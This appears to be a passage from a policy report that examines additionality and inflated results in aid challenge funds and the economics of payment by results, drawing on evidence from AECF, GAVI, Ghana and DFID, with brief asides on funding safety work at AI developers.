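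Suppose a company plans to spend $400,000 on a project and then wins a grant of $500,000. If total spending on the project rises to $900,000, input additionality is complete. If it rises only to $500,000, the company has withdrawn all its own money, and each dollar of the grant has added 20 cents to total spending. Even in the first case, output additionality could be zero, because the extra money might pay for a factory that stands idle.

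AECF's main evidence on inputs was leverage. In its impact report for 2014, AECF claimed $2.78 of matched and third-party investment for every dollar of its own. Ecorys found that companies had sometimes allocated this money to the project before they applied. In one case the third-party contribution was an earlier donor's grant, which the company had already spent when AECF's project began. AECF had also accepted the difference between what managers earned and what they thought they should earn as a matching contribution. KPMG called it entirely reasonable to count management time, since small firms lack cash. It is fair to count hours worked at a known wage, but a manager's opinion of a proper salary does not measure investment.

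Outputs and behaviour are harder to predict than spending, so a fund has to judge before the award whether the grant is likely to change anything. Heinrich's guidance for DCED sets out eight criteria. At least one of the first three must hold: the company lacks the money, lacks the skill or is unwilling to invest. The fund should also have good reason to believe that the company cannot get the same help commercially or from another donor, and that the project will not displace companies that already serve the market or are ready to enter it without a subsidy.

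The last two criteria strengthen the case for a grant but are not normally enough on their own. One is that the grant brings in investment that others would not otherwise have made. The other is that the grant's conditions, or the donor's related work, improve the company's wider business or the business environment.

The Africa Enterprise Challenge Fund (AECF) asked its staff to judge whether each project would probably go ahead without the fund, with only minor changes in scale or timing. If so, the project was ineligible.

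### The dispute over what companies would have done

Ecorys gave the sampled projects these scores for additionality:

| What would have happened without AECF | Score | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| The project would not have gone ahead | 4 | 13 |
| It probably would not have gone ahead | 3 | 9 |
| It could probably have gone ahead | 2 | 6 |
| It would definitely have gone ahead | 1 | 2 |

Eight of the 30 projects that Ecorys scored, or 27%, looked ineligible under the fund's own rule. These scores do not support Ecorys's conclusion that additionality was in question for half of the case studies. Ecorys could reach half only by also counting the nine projects that probably did need the money.

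Even that figure may be too high. KPMG objected that the scoring left out DCED's third criterion, unwillingness. AECF's management made the same point in its formal response, distinguishing whether a company could have carried out a project without support from whether it would have. The wording of Ecorys's scale supports their objection. A project scored 2 if the company had other affordable funds, regardless of whether the company would have used them. Three multinationals with ready access to capital received this score. Ecorys had heard the argument from large companies and was reluctant to accept it, because a grantee has little reason to admit that it did not need the money.

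The objection to the scoring is therefore valid, but it does not show that the grants to multinationals were additional. To show that a rich company was unwilling to proceed without a grant, the fund would need a record of what the company had decided before it applied, such as a budget request that its managers had turned down. Ecorys did find one sign that some companies were willing to begin without the promise of a grant. In a number of cases, companies had started their projects while AECF was still processing the applications. Some of these projects then ran into delays, so the grant may still have helped.

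A grant to an AI developer would also depend on whether the developer was unwilling to do the work without it. Neither side in this dispute had the evidence to settle that question in the aid case.

KPMG cited a review of 82 projects in AECF's 2014 impact report. Of these, 42 reported higher productivity and profit, 32 a stronger brand and 22 an advantage over competitors. These are mostly gains to the company, and Heinrich advises donors to decline support if the benefits go mainly to the company. The review also compares each company with its own past rather than with what it would have done without the grant. It therefore does little to counter the evaluators' findings.

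The grantees and other applicants who answered Ecorys's survey gave more mixed answers. Only 8% said that the project would, or probably would, have gone ahead in the same way without AECF, and 44% said that it would not. Nearly half said it would have happened later (34%) or on a smaller scale (13%). In addition, 43% said they would still have gone ahead on costlier terms, such as a loan with interest. A grant can therefore be additional and still be more generous than necessary.

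### How a beneficiary figure is built

AECF reported that its projects benefited 1.39 million households in 2014, or about 7 million people, who gained $117 million between them. An invented seed company shows how the fund arrived at such figures:

1. The company reports its "last hard number", the last figure in the chain that comes from its own records. Suppose it sold 100 tonnes of maize seed.
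2. The fund manager converts sales into households. If each household buys 10 kilograms, there are 10,000 of them.
3. It subtracts the households that the company served before the grant. If there were 2,000, the "net" number is 8,000.
4. It estimates each household's gain over the year, after subtracting extra costs and what the household would have earned otherwise. Suppose this comes to $100.
5. It multiplies, which gives a total benefit of $800,000. It also assumes five people to a household, which gives 40,000 people.

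Only the sales figure comes from records. The Africa Enterprise Challenge Fund acknowledged that a seed producer is unlikely to know who all its users are or how the seed performed in their fields. Most cases had no control group, so the estimate of what farmers would have earned otherwise relied heavily on assumptions.

DCED publishes a standard for measuring such results, and *Measuring Results in Challenge Funds* (Kessler 2013) explains how to apply it. The fund draws a results chain for each project and chooses an indicator for every step. It then measures the change and estimates how much of it the project caused. When Ecorys visited, AECF had applied the standard in some funding windows and was still extending it to others. The standard helps prevent several kinds of inflated results, but it works better against some than others.

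Projects often have an impact only after the report is due, so a fund may be tempted to report a projection instead. Kessler recommends a small baseline survey before anything has changed, then regular measurement of each indicator, so that readers can tell a forecast from a finding. Evaluators also find it hard to avoid forecasts. Many of the projects that Ecorys visited were too young to show an impact, so it scored them on its own estimate of their future impact.

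AECF's "net" figure excludes the households that companies had served beforehand, but not those they would have gone on to reach without the grant. The exclusion lowered AECF's 2014 total of 1.45 million by about 4%. If the seed company would have grown from 20 tonnes to 50 without the grant, 5,000 households would have had the seed anyway, and the grant accounts for 5,000 households instead of 8,000.

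The DCED standard deals with half of this problem. It covers how much of a farmer's gain is due to the company's project rather than to good rain or higher prices. The eight criteria address the separate question of whether the company would have run the project without the grant. Heinrich notes that AECF presented the full impact of its projects and said that it was making a "contribution", without calculating its own share.

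**Self-reports.** Companies in five Kenyan projects estimated that they had reached 34% of the households they had forecast, but Ecorys, the evaluator, put the figure below 14%. Kessler says that fund managers should visit companies to validate their reports and check a small number of beneficiaries. AECF made such visits at least once a year, but Ecorys thought that some of the visit reports simply accepted the company's statistics. Ecorys also urged the fund manager to stop relying on farmers whom the company had selected, since they tended to be the satisfied ones.

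**Extrapolation from small samples.** Suppose visitors interview ten of the seed company's 8,000 new households, chosen at random, and find an average gain of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The 95% margin of error is about $70 either way, so the total benefit could be anywhere from about $0.2 million to $1.4 million. If the company chooses the ten households, the true figure could easily fall outside that range. Kessler accepts small samples for most projects and reserves larger studies for those that are big, innovative or likely to change a market. This makes sense when a few projects produce most of the benefit.

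AECF's largest project, the reality television series *Shamba Shape-Up*, did have a large study. The show gives East African farms a makeover and teaches viewers how to raise their yields. Researchers surveyed 10,000 households and estimated that the show had benefited 429,000 households in 2013, by $24.7 million in all. For 2014, AECF scaled both numbers up by the growth in the audience, to 515,000 households and $30 million. It thought this might be conservative, because the study had covered only maize and dairy farmers. But this assumes that new viewers gained as much as earlier ones. The show made up 37% of all the households that AECF counted that year. Together with a solar power company in Kenya and a farm supplier in Ethiopia, it accounted for about 60%, so an error in any of these three estimates would matter more than errors in dozens of the others.

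**Benefits claimed by several funders.** If three donors support the seed company and each reports all of the company's 8,000 new households, adding up their reports gives 24,000. Ecorys could not adjust its value-for-money figures for funding from other donors, such as the American aid agency USAID, which had supported some of the same companies. Kessler's guidance on reporting begins with acknowledging others' contributions, which alerts readers to the overlap but does not divide the households among the donors.

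AECF's management accepted much of the criticism. It agreed that impact figures still relied to a significant extent on information from grantees and on very small samples of beneficiaries, and added that most challenge funds had the same problem. Ecorys, the evaluator, had also found farmers who lost out because they switched to oilseeds before there was a market for them, and had heard of a grantee that used the subsidy to keep prices low and competitors away. Management read the evaluation too favourably when it said it was "very pleased" that Ecorys had recorded no negative side effects.

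### What the totals say about value for money

AECF calculated that, by the end of 2014, its projects had produced $4.69 of benefit for each dollar it had disbursed. Ecorys included the fund's overheads and got $2.70. When it also counted the money that companies had put in, the figure fell to $1.06. That calculation left out some of the companies' spending in 2014, so the true figure may have been below $1. It also left out the future benefits of young projects, which would raise the figure.

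Nearly two-thirds of the recorded benefit came from two of the eight windows. One was the General Window, the oldest, for which AECF warned that the data was of lower quality. The other was Research into Business, which supports companies that turn agricultural research into products. The television series must account for over 90% of the households recorded in that window, because no other window recorded as many as 515,000. Ecorys visited two of the window's 17 projects and found both performing poorly, but the window still ranked best in the fund on value for money.

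None of these ratios excludes benefits that would have arisen without AECF. Ecorys called the overall value for money slightly positive, but the data can't support that. A sounder conclusion is that some projects clearly helped many rural households, but nobody knew whether the fund as a whole was worth its cost.

### Australia's more favourable case

Australia's aid agency ran the Enterprise Challenge Fund in the Pacific and South-East Asia from 2007 to 2013. At A$20.5 million, it was much smaller than AECF, and it paid up to half the cost of each project. Heinrich reports that in 2010 the fund manager assessed what would have happened to 21 projects without the grants. It concluded that 11 would never have happened and five might have started five to ten years later, with fewer or no benefits for the poor. The other five could have gone ahead at some stage, but would probably have achieved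 less for development.

These figures are better than AECF's, but they come from the fund manager, which was judging its own choices. A 2012 survey of grantees suggests that much of the grants' effect was to start projects sooner. In the survey, 90% said that without the grants their projects would not have started when they did, but 60% said they would have started within three to five years and another 10% within six to ten. At most about 30% would therefore never have started, compared with the fund manager's estimate of just over half.

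The fund's best-known project was WING, a mobile payment service in Cambodia. The company was going to launch in the cities anyway, but expanding into the countryside cost too much to justify commercially. According to DCED's *Donor support to partner companies changes their behaviour*, the grant covered 25% of the cost of the rural expansion and went mainly on marketing and teaching people to use the service. The fund measured the grant's effect by counting only transactions started by rural customers. This is a sensible way to separate the fund's results from the company's, although some rural customers would no doubt have found the service eventually without the grant.

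DFAT's guidance describes the same project less carefully. It reports that 6% of Cambodian adults sent about $1.5 billion through WING in 2013, equal to 10% of the country's GDP. That total covers the whole company, including the urban business that needed no grant.

Some evidence also points to behavioural additionality. In more than half of the 21 Australian projects, the companies later invested more money and expanded beyond their original plans. DCED takes this as a sign that grants can change how much firms invest in activities that help the poor. The companies may have invested more just because the projects were succeeding, but they were spending their own money, which is harder to fake than a survey answer.

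The Australian fund had many of AECF's weaknesses. Ecorys compared the two and found that the Australian fund had also begun with light monitoring and adopted the DCED standard only midway, in 2010. Its selection committee complained that it had too little information to make decisions, and companies supplied most of the data on results. The fund manager's costs were also high, at 36% compared with about 18% at AECF, though the gap was partly because the Australian fund had finished and its figure included all its costs.

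### What a better comparison would need

These two funds were among the better documented. Brain and colleagues reviewed enterprise challenge funds in 2014 and concluded that the funds' development impact could not be established with confidence. In a 2013 review cited by Kessler, Heinrich found that published results were generally anecdotal and often leaned towards success stories. DCED found few studies that looked at both results and additionality, which is whether a project would have gone ahead without the grant. A fund needs both to know what its money achieved, because a project that raised incomes might have done so without the grant, and one that depended on the grant might have helped nobody.

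Evaluators can use rejected applicants to estimate how many funded projects would have gone ahead anyway. A Dutch government programme that subsidised investment in developing countries checked on the projects it had turned down and found that 15% had started without its help. The share of funded projects that would have done the same could well be higher, since the winners presumably had better plans and could more easily find money elsewhere. Heinrich therefore suggests comparing grantees with companies that only just missed out, which should resemble them more closely, though most challenge funds had never tried this.

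## Why paying for a measured result can misdirect effort

Most of the African companies that Ecorys visited had missed the forecasts that helped them win their grants. A donor can make forecasts matter less by paying only for verified results, which aid agencies call payment by results. An inflated forecast then earns the grantee nothing, but the grantee has a reason to raise the measured number in whatever way is easiest. Economists had worked out many of the consequences before the method became popular in aid.

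### Effort leaves the work that earns nothing

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a principal who pays an agent for work with several parts. In a challenge fund, the donor is the principal and the grantee is the agent. One of the paper's examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. If both kinds of teaching take the same effort per hour and only basic skills earn a bonus, a teacher who responds to money will teach only basic skills. Economists call this the multitask problem.

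Holmstrom and Milgrom's main proof concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how carefully the builder works. The proof assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and is willing to divide it between speed and care as the owner wishes. It also assumes that a job done without care is worthless, however quickly it is finished. Under a fixed fee, the owner gets some of both. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, however small, the builder puts all the work into speed and the job is worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

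The result is extreme because its assumptions are extreme, but it fits a pattern that had puzzled economists. Bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home renovation and common in commercial construction, where buyers can better specify and check quality. So whether a donor should pay for one result depends partly on how well the donor can measure the others.

IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* recommends rewarding every part of the job, and adds that the problem is more likely in knowledge jobs such as software engineering and academic work. But *Misaligned Agents* (2026) points out that stronger rewards for a poorly measured part of the job make gaming worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the work instead, so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A fund could likewise pay one grantee by results and give another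 an ordinary grant for exploratory work. This is harder inside a single company, because its managers can move staff from one project to the other.

### What a distorted measure costs

The economist George Baker developed a model for the many cases in which a measure is useful but imperfect. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a simple version with two tasks.

Suppose a donor wants better-educated children and pays a charity for each pupil who sits the final exam at primary school. The charity can teach well (*a*₁) or press unprepared pupils to sit the exam (*a*₂). Its effort *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂) produces

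- true value *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂
- a measured result *g*·*a* = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂
- a cost to the charity of |*a*|²/2 = (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2.

The donor pays *b* for each unit of the measured result, so the charity chooses *a* to maximise *b*(*g*·*a*) − |*a*|²/2, which gives *a* = *bg*. The charity therefore divides its effort according to the weights in the measure, *g*, regardless of what the donor values.

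The payment itself only moves money from the donor to the charity. Their joint surplus is the true value minus the cost of effort:

*b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²|*g*|²/2.

This is greatest when

*b* = *f*·*g*/|*g*|²,

and the surplus is then

(*f*·*g*)²/(2|*g*|²) = |*f*|²cos²θ/2,

where θ is the angle between *f* and *g*. As Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows, cos²θ is the share of the best possible surplus that the donor and charity can still get with the measure they have. If *g* points the same way as *f*, they lose nothing. If the two are at right angles, payment is useless. The length of *g* doesn't matter, because a donor whose measure counts everything twice can simply halve the rate.

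Now let only good teaching have value, so that *f* = (1, 0).

| Measure *g* | Best rate *b* | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), perfect | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 1/10 | 1/20 | −4 |

In the bottom row, pressing pupils to sit the exam raises the count three times as fast as teaching them well. If the donor pays the full rate of 1, the charity chooses *a* = (1, 3), which produces value of 1 at a cost of 5. The charity still comes out ahead because the donor pays it 10, ten times the value produced.

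When the measure is poor, incentives should therefore be weak. In this model, a donor does worse by paying more than twice the best rate than by paying nothing for results. For the measure (1, 3), twice the best rate is only 1/5.

The donor seldom knows how distorted its measure is, which is another reason for caution. Suppose it believes the measure is (1, 1) and pays 1/2, but the measure is really (1, 3). The surplus is −0.75, which is 0.80 below the best possible. If it instead believes the measure is (1, 3) and pays 1/10, but the measure is really (1, 1), the surplus is only 0.16 below the best possible.

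### Gaming and distortion

Pressing unprepared pupils to sit an exam is gaming, because it raises the measure and achieves nothing else. Clist and Verschoor (2014), in *The Conceptual Basis of Payment by Results*, retell a purer case from Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that once paid its secretaries by the keystroke. The company stopped when it found secretaries spending their lunch breaks tapping a single key over and over. Ederer, Holden and Meyer mention another form of gaming, in which people exploit classification rules to make their performance look better than it is.

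Clist and Verschoor worry more about distortion, in which every task is useful but the measure rewards them in the wrong proportions. In one of their examples, *f* = (2, 1) and *g* = (1, 2), so the more valuable task earns half as much as the other. With Baker's cost function, the best rate is 0.8 and the surplus is 1.6, which is 36% less than the 2.5 from a perfect measure. Overpaying does less harm than in the gaming examples, since a rate of 1 still yields a surplus of 1.5. So the case for worrying more about distortion has to rest on how common it is. Distortion is also harder to spot, because nobody is doing anything disreputable. Clist and Verschoor cite a Chinese programme that paid schools to reduce anaemia and may have taken effort away from teaching, lowering some test scores.

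### Why past correlation is a poor guide

Donors look for a measure that has moved with the thing they care about. In the exam example, nobody presses unprepared pupils to sit the exam until someone pays for the measured result. Until then, *a*₂ is zero and a measure of (1, 3) matches the true value exactly. The donor's data would show a perfect correlation even though the measure is the worst in the table.

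In an example from Gibbons, a division's earnings and its parent company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the economy. A manager whose pay depends on earnings can still raise them by neglecting the long-term work that the share price reflects. So the donor needs to know how each action a grantee might take would change the measure and the goal, and Baker observed that this is much harder to estimate than an ordinary correlation.

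Courty and Marschke, cited by Clist and Verschoor, tested the same point and found that measures tracked their underlying goals less closely once money depended on the measures. The gap between measure and goal can also widen over time, because grantees keep looking for easier ways to raise the number.

Milestones and targets also encourage gaming. A grantee that has passed its target gains nothing by going further, and one that is hopelessly behind may stop trying. Gibbons describes managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings grew every year. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at some cost to the company. Challenge funds that release money at milestones give grantees similar reasons to manage the timing of results.

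### When one task takes time from another

In Baker's model, extra work on one task does not make the other harder, so it is nearly always worth paying something for results, although the best rate may be tiny. *The Design of Performance Pay in Education* (Neal 2011) shows that even a small payment may not be worthwhile when tasks compete for the same hours.

Suppose a teacher will do an amount *t* of good teaching without a bonus. Coaching for the test is half as valuable as good teaching but raises the measured score three times as fast. Any bonus, however small, then leads the teacher to spend all their time coaching. The school's surplus is *t* without a bonus and at most *t*/2 + 1/8 with one, so the bonus is worth paying only if *t* is below 1/4. A school whose teachers are often absent might gain from it, but a school with conscientious teachers would lose.

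Doing more of one task can also make another easier. In Budde's example of this, a measure that would preserve half the surplus if the tasks were independent preserves three-quarters of it.

Competition for time seems the more likely problem at an AI developer, because experienced researchers and computing time are scarce. A grant for one measured safety result could draw both away from safety work that the company was already doing but nobody was measuring. The fund would still get its result on schedule, and would notice the loss only if it knew what the same people had been working on before.

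### What grantees care about

A fund can reduce the problem by choosing grantees that care about the part of the work it cannot measure. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) applies this idea to companies that want both profit and social impact. Profit is easier to measure, so a company that strongly rewards its manager for profit risks losing the impact. If it appoints a manager who cares more about impact than its investors do, it can offer strong rewards for profit without that loss.

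Competition may favour organisations that are more willing to game the measure. Clist and Verschoor expect such organisations to offer more competitive bids for results contracts, because they spend no effort on work that the measure ignores. A donor that always takes the cheapest bid would gradually fill its portfolio with them.

Payment can also weaken existing motives. Clist and Verschoor describe an experiment in Israel in which day-care centres introduced small fines for parents who picked up their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Most of this evidence concerns individuals, and a company may react differently. But a company's researchers are individuals, and some of them may care more about safety than the managers who sign the contract do.

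### Who bears the risk

A grantee may do everything right and still miss the result through bad luck. In Budde's version of Baker's model, the measure also contains random noise with variance σ², and *r* stands for how strongly the grantee dislikes risk. The best rate falls to

*b* = *f*·*g*/(|*g*|² + *r*σ²),

and the donor has to pay a risk premium of *rb*²σ²/2 to persuade the grantee to sign. If the measure is perfect apart from noise and *r*σ² is 1, the best rate is 1/2 and the surplus is 1/4, exactly as with the noiseless but distorted measure (1, 1).

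Making recipients wait for the money adds to the donor's cost. Clist (2016), in *Payment By Results In Development Aid*, imagines a recipient with a 50% chance of earning $10 million. The offer is worth $5 million to a recipient that doesn't mind risk and less to one that does. If the money would arrive three years after the work, and the recipient must borrow at 15% a year in the meantime, the offer is worth only about $3.3 million even to a recipient that doesn't mind risk. To make it worth $5 million to that recipient, the donor would have to promise about $15 million.

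Small organisations tend to dislike risk most and have the least cash, so a university laboratory or a small non-profit might not bid at all. Payment by results therefore favours rich bidders, just as scoring bids on leverage does.

Making the grantee carry the risk of failure is useful only if it leads to better work. Donors sometimes present the transfer of risk as a benefit in itself, but Clist and Dercon (2014) reject this in *12 Principles for Payment By Results (PbR) In International Development*, because a large donor spreads its money over many projects and can bear a failure more easily than the recipient can. They imagine a government that has invested heavily in vaccination when extreme rains damage its harvest and roads. The government misses its vaccination target and loses the aid just when the economy is suffering.

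This part of the theory predicts that if risk is costly, employers in uncertain businesses should use less performance pay. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that research has not supported this prediction well. One possible reason is that employers in uncertain settings often don't know what the worker should do, so they have more to gain from paying for the outcome and letting the worker choose the method.

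### When payment by results suits a task

Clist and Verschoor reduce the decision to a single criterion, which is whether the benefits of payment by results outweigh its costs, compared with other ways of giving aid. They group the relevant factors under six headings, the first of which is how well the measure reflects the goal. Clist and Dercon expand the advice into twelve principles, which in brief are:

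1. The benefit comes from tying money to measured performance. If the work needs a large upfront payment or has no unambiguous measure, another method is probably better.
2. The quality of the measure should decide whether to pay by results and how strongly. It must keep tracking the goal after money depends on it.
3. Distortion deserves more concern than gaming.
4. Transferring risk is useful only as a way to sharpen incentives.
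5. If donor and recipient want exactly the same thing, payment by results adds costs and no effort.
6. A donor that can observe effort should pay for the effort directly.
7. The recipient should have a good deal of control over the result.
8. Verification is costly, and the results must be very hard to dispute, even in court.
9. Fines and rewards can erode people's own commitment, which may not return when the payments stop.
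10. The donor must be able to commit for long enough, and to refuse payment when the result is missing. A contract of under five years may be too short.
11. If the only evidence of success is the measure that earned the money, donors should treat it with caution and track other outcomes too.
12. Prizes and other competitions can also reward performance.

The fifth principle contradicts advice that was common among donors. DFID's draft criteria had favoured recipients that shared the donor's priorities, partly because such recipients are less likely to game the measure. Clist and Verschoor reply that the payment also changes these recipients' behaviour the least. Clist and Dercon think it is unclear which effect is larger in practice.

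A fund that combines competition with payment for results is combining two methods that suit different grantees. Copestake and O'Riordan found that challenge funds work most cheaply when donor and grantee share a goal, but payment by results has most to offer when they don't. An AI developer that has judged a piece of safety research not worth doing doesn't share the fund's goal. Payment could change its decision, but the developer would have little reason of its own to protect whatever the measure leaves out.

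### The case for cash on delivery

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, is more optimistic. Under its proposal for "cash on delivery" aid, a donor pays a recipient government a set amount for each result, such as each additional child who completes primary school. The government decides how to achieve the result. According to Clist and Verschoor, the Center requires only a good measure of progress and a credible way to verify it. It doesn't require the government to share the donor's priorities, and Clist and Verschoor find this position more credible than DFID's. The Center wants contracts of at least five years, so that governments have time to try new approaches.

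Baker's model can show how much this freedom might be worth. Suppose ten methods might work in a country, but only one does, and only the government knows which. A donor that prescribes the method can do no better than spread the effort evenly over all ten, which yields a surplus of 1/20 if *f* is 1 for the method that works. The donor would get the same surplus by paying at the best rate on the badly distorted measure (1, 3), and five times as much with the measure (1, 1). A donor that knows very little about methods can therefore accept quite a poor measure, provided it keeps the rate low.

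But a government that is free to improve its teaching methods can also use that freedom to raise the count without teaching better. If it shares the donor's aims, an ordinary grant gives it the same freedom with no measure to game.

Cash on delivery also depends on the donor's willingness to withhold money. A poor country that misses its target still has poor people who need help. If the donor makes up the loss through another programme, the government learns that it will be paid regardless. The Center accepts that countries hit by disasters may need extra aid but wants it to come through other channels, so someone must still decide what counts as a disaster. Withholding money would be easier for a fund that pays AI developers, because no poor families would lose help as a result.

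The remaining disagreement is about how often a good enough measure exists. Clist thinks payment by results is the best choice in a fairly small range of cases. The answer isn't obvious even for the Center's own example, the number of children who complete primary school. An auditor can count them, but Clist and Verschoor use the same count as their main example of a distorted measure, because a government that discourages pupils from dropping out or repeating a year can raise it without teaching them any better.

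## How payment by results has worked and been gamed in aid programmes

Donors have used payment by results often enough for evaluators to look for the problems economists predicted. Evaluators have found many results that were wrong or meant very little. They have proved gaming much less often, because that requires both an independent source that contradicts the reported number and evidence that the grantee raised it for the money. Most of the evidence concerns governments, clinics and charities, with only a little about companies.

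### Over-reported vaccinations

The main case of over-reporting comes from GAVI, an alliance of donors that has helped poorer countries vaccinate children since 2000. *Payment by Results in Aid* (Dijkstra, 2023) describes its first programme, which paid each government a fixed sum for two years. From the third year, the government received $20 for each additional child, above a starting level, who was vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The count came from the government's own records, and auditors had to check it.

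Suppose a country has a million infants a year. Actual vaccination coverage rises from 60% to 65%, but the records show 75%. GAVI should pay for 50,000 additional children but instead pays for 150,000. At $20 per recorded child, it spends $60 for each additional child actually vaccinated.

Household surveys offer a check on official figures, because interviewers ask families directly and no payment depends on the answers. Dijkstra cites Sandefur and Glassman (2015), who compared the two and found that over-reporting often explained the apparent gains. Lim and colleagues (2008) had already found that GAVI's audits did not work well. *Payment by results in international development* (Clist, 2018) adds that the official records had been reliable until money depended on them, and concludes that GAVI paid too much for the progress countries made.

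The surveys show that the numbers were too high, but not that governments lied. Clist, in *What works for Payment by Results Mechanisms in DFID Programmes* (2017), points out that honest officials would produce the same bias if they mostly rechecked figures that looked too low. *The future of routine immunization in the developing world* lists other causes, such as outdated population figures, doses that clinics count twice, and doses for older children that they record as doses for infants, but also staff fabricating reports to meet targets. Large gaps between official and survey coverage are common. *Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions* reports that the two differed by more than 10% in 32 of the 73 countries eligible for GAVI support in 2011–2015.

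Ethiopia had one of the widest gaps between recorded and surveyed coverage. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) reports that health facilities' data had put coverage above 95% since 2015, while surveys in 2016 and 2019 found 53% and 61%. Payment is a poor explanation for this gap. A GAVI board paper that Clist quotes lists Ethiopia in 2016 among the countries that could not receive performance payments because their records did not match international estimates.

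GAVI's support may have worked even though its measure was faulty. Dykstra and colleagues (2015), whom Clist cites, studied countries close to the income limit for support and found no robust effect on vaccination. But *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys and estimated that coverage rose by about 8 percentage points in eligible countries, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14 points. That estimate covers all of GAVI's support, so it doesn't show that the $20 payments helped.

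Countries that apply to GAVI must now have a national coverage survey from the past five years, according to *Implementing WHO guidance on conducting and analysing vaccination coverage cluster surveys*. Surveys make coverage figures more reliable, but they don't ensure that payments go to the right countries. The board paper concluded that the performance payments of 2014–2016 had largely rewarded countries with coverage above 90% for keeping it there.

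### Targets met without the result

The clearest case of fabrication is from Ghana. From 2008, four donors and the national government funded grants to local districts. Most of the money depended on performance conditions, such as publishing accounts and holding meetings, and independent consultants visited every district to check. Between 2008 and 2013 the share of districts that met the minimum conditions rose from 36% to 96%.

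Sabbi and Stroh (2020), whose study Dijkstra summarises, compared the districts' scores with an index of local public services. Across 216 districts the correlation was 0.11, so the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in services. The researchers also studied three districts closely. In one, officials held meetings that interested nobody, and in another they wrote minutes for meetings that never took place. The false minutes are proof of gaming, but only in one district. The weak correlation may not be due to gaming, since a district can publish its accounts on time and still run poor schools.

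In two pilots, Britain's DFID paid the governments of Rwanda and Ethiopia for the number of pupils who sat key exams, which was a poor measure of learning. It also paid Rwanda for improvements in teachers' English, but different teachers took different tests under different conditions, so nobody could tell whether their English had improved.

In Ethiopia, DFID paid for additional exam passes, even though examiners grade on a curve, which should keep the pass rate steady however much pupils learn. But the pass rate rose after the national exam agency changed its statistical method, and DFID paid for the rise. Clist gives no evidence that the agency made the change for the money, so this is at most suspected gaming. The pilot needed only about 300 additional passes a year to justify its extra cost, but independent evaluators found no evidence that it had improved performance.

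A measure can also mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. DFID paid charities in Pakistan according to how many reproductive health services they provided. Programme data looked good, and independent consultants approved of the progress in 2015. A later evaluation found that, on most indicators, the project's areas had done no better than control areas or had done worse. The charities may have counted their clients correctly, but a clinic can fill up with women who would otherwise have gone to another one, and only a comparison with other areas would show this.

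### Easy beneficiaries, neglected work and low targets

A grantee can also meet a target by choosing people who are easy to help, which evaluators call cherry-picking. Dijkstra found that schemes aimed explicitly at poor people usually reached them, while schemes without that aim often made access less equal. In 2011 the Tanzanian government began paying clinics for maternal and child care, and better-off clinics earned much more than poorer ones. The better-off clinics may simply have had more staff and medicine, so the gap is evidence of unequal rewards rather than gaming.

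Nepal's Employment Fund paid training providers when their trainees had jobs three and six months after training. It paid more for disadvantaged trainees to try to prevent cherry-picking, and evaluators found no obvious cases of it.

The evidence that grantees neglect work that earns them no payment is mixed. Interviewees in Tanzania said staff attitudes and teamwork had improved in maternal and child care but not in other services. An evaluation of the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, found that the fund's focus on numbers had reduced attention to quality in more than half of the recipient countries. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, evaluators tracked several services that earned clinics no payment and found no decline. Clist calls this particularly strong evidence but notes that the paid services had not improved much either. Staff who hardly responded to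 the payments had little reason to neglect other work.

Donors most often take part in gaming by agreeing to low targets, because a donor that has promised to spend money also wants the recipient to succeed. A review of the first 27 operations under the World Bank's Program for Results found that they tended to use easy indicators, some of which rewarded routine actions. In Nepal's education programme, learning outcomes determined only 0.1% of the funding.

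Donors may also change a target after the recipient misses it. Dijkstra reports that Lee and Medina (2019) surveyed 46 staff at five aid agencies. Sixty per cent said they tended to change indicators that recipients had not met, because withholding money was politically difficult. Just over half had experience of reducing or ending payments, but the money then often went to another part of the same project.

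In Rwanda, a ministry could gain by missing a target tied to European Union aid. When the government met a target, the EU paid the money to the finance ministry. When the government missed one, the EU sometimes gave the money to the responsible ministry's sector as ordinary project aid.

### The Girls' Education Challenge

DFID's Girls' Education Challenge was a challenge fund that also paid for results, with much stricter checks. *Accessing, staying and succeeding in basic education*, a review by ICAI, Britain's aid watchdog, calls it the largest donor programme ever aimed at marginalised girls. The first phase had a budget of £355 million and supported 37 projects in 18 countries. In 15 of those projects, part of the charity's funding depended on results. Clist puts that part at 10%.

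*GEC Process Review Report* (Griffiths, Craft and colleagues, 2016) describes a rushed start. The fund manager had ten working days between signing its contract and opening the first competition, and nobody had yet decided how to measure results. Many bidders thought payment by results meant payment at milestones, and some agreed to put their entire budgets at risk.

The fund's first rule for measuring learning set a different target for each group of girls, based on the scores of girls in higher grades. The fund manager replaced it with a single target, an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations over a control group. That would move an average girl from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

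Suppose girls in a project raise their average reading score from 40 to 52, while girls in similar communities outside the project go from 41 to 49. The project's girls gained 12 points and the others gained 8, so the project gets credit for 4 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 4/20 = 0.2 standard deviations, which just meets the project's target.

This is a much better measure than AECF's counts of households, because it subtracts the progress that girls would have made anyway. But its accuracy depends on how comparable the control group is. The charities did not assign communities at random, so the two groups might have progressed at different rates even without the project.

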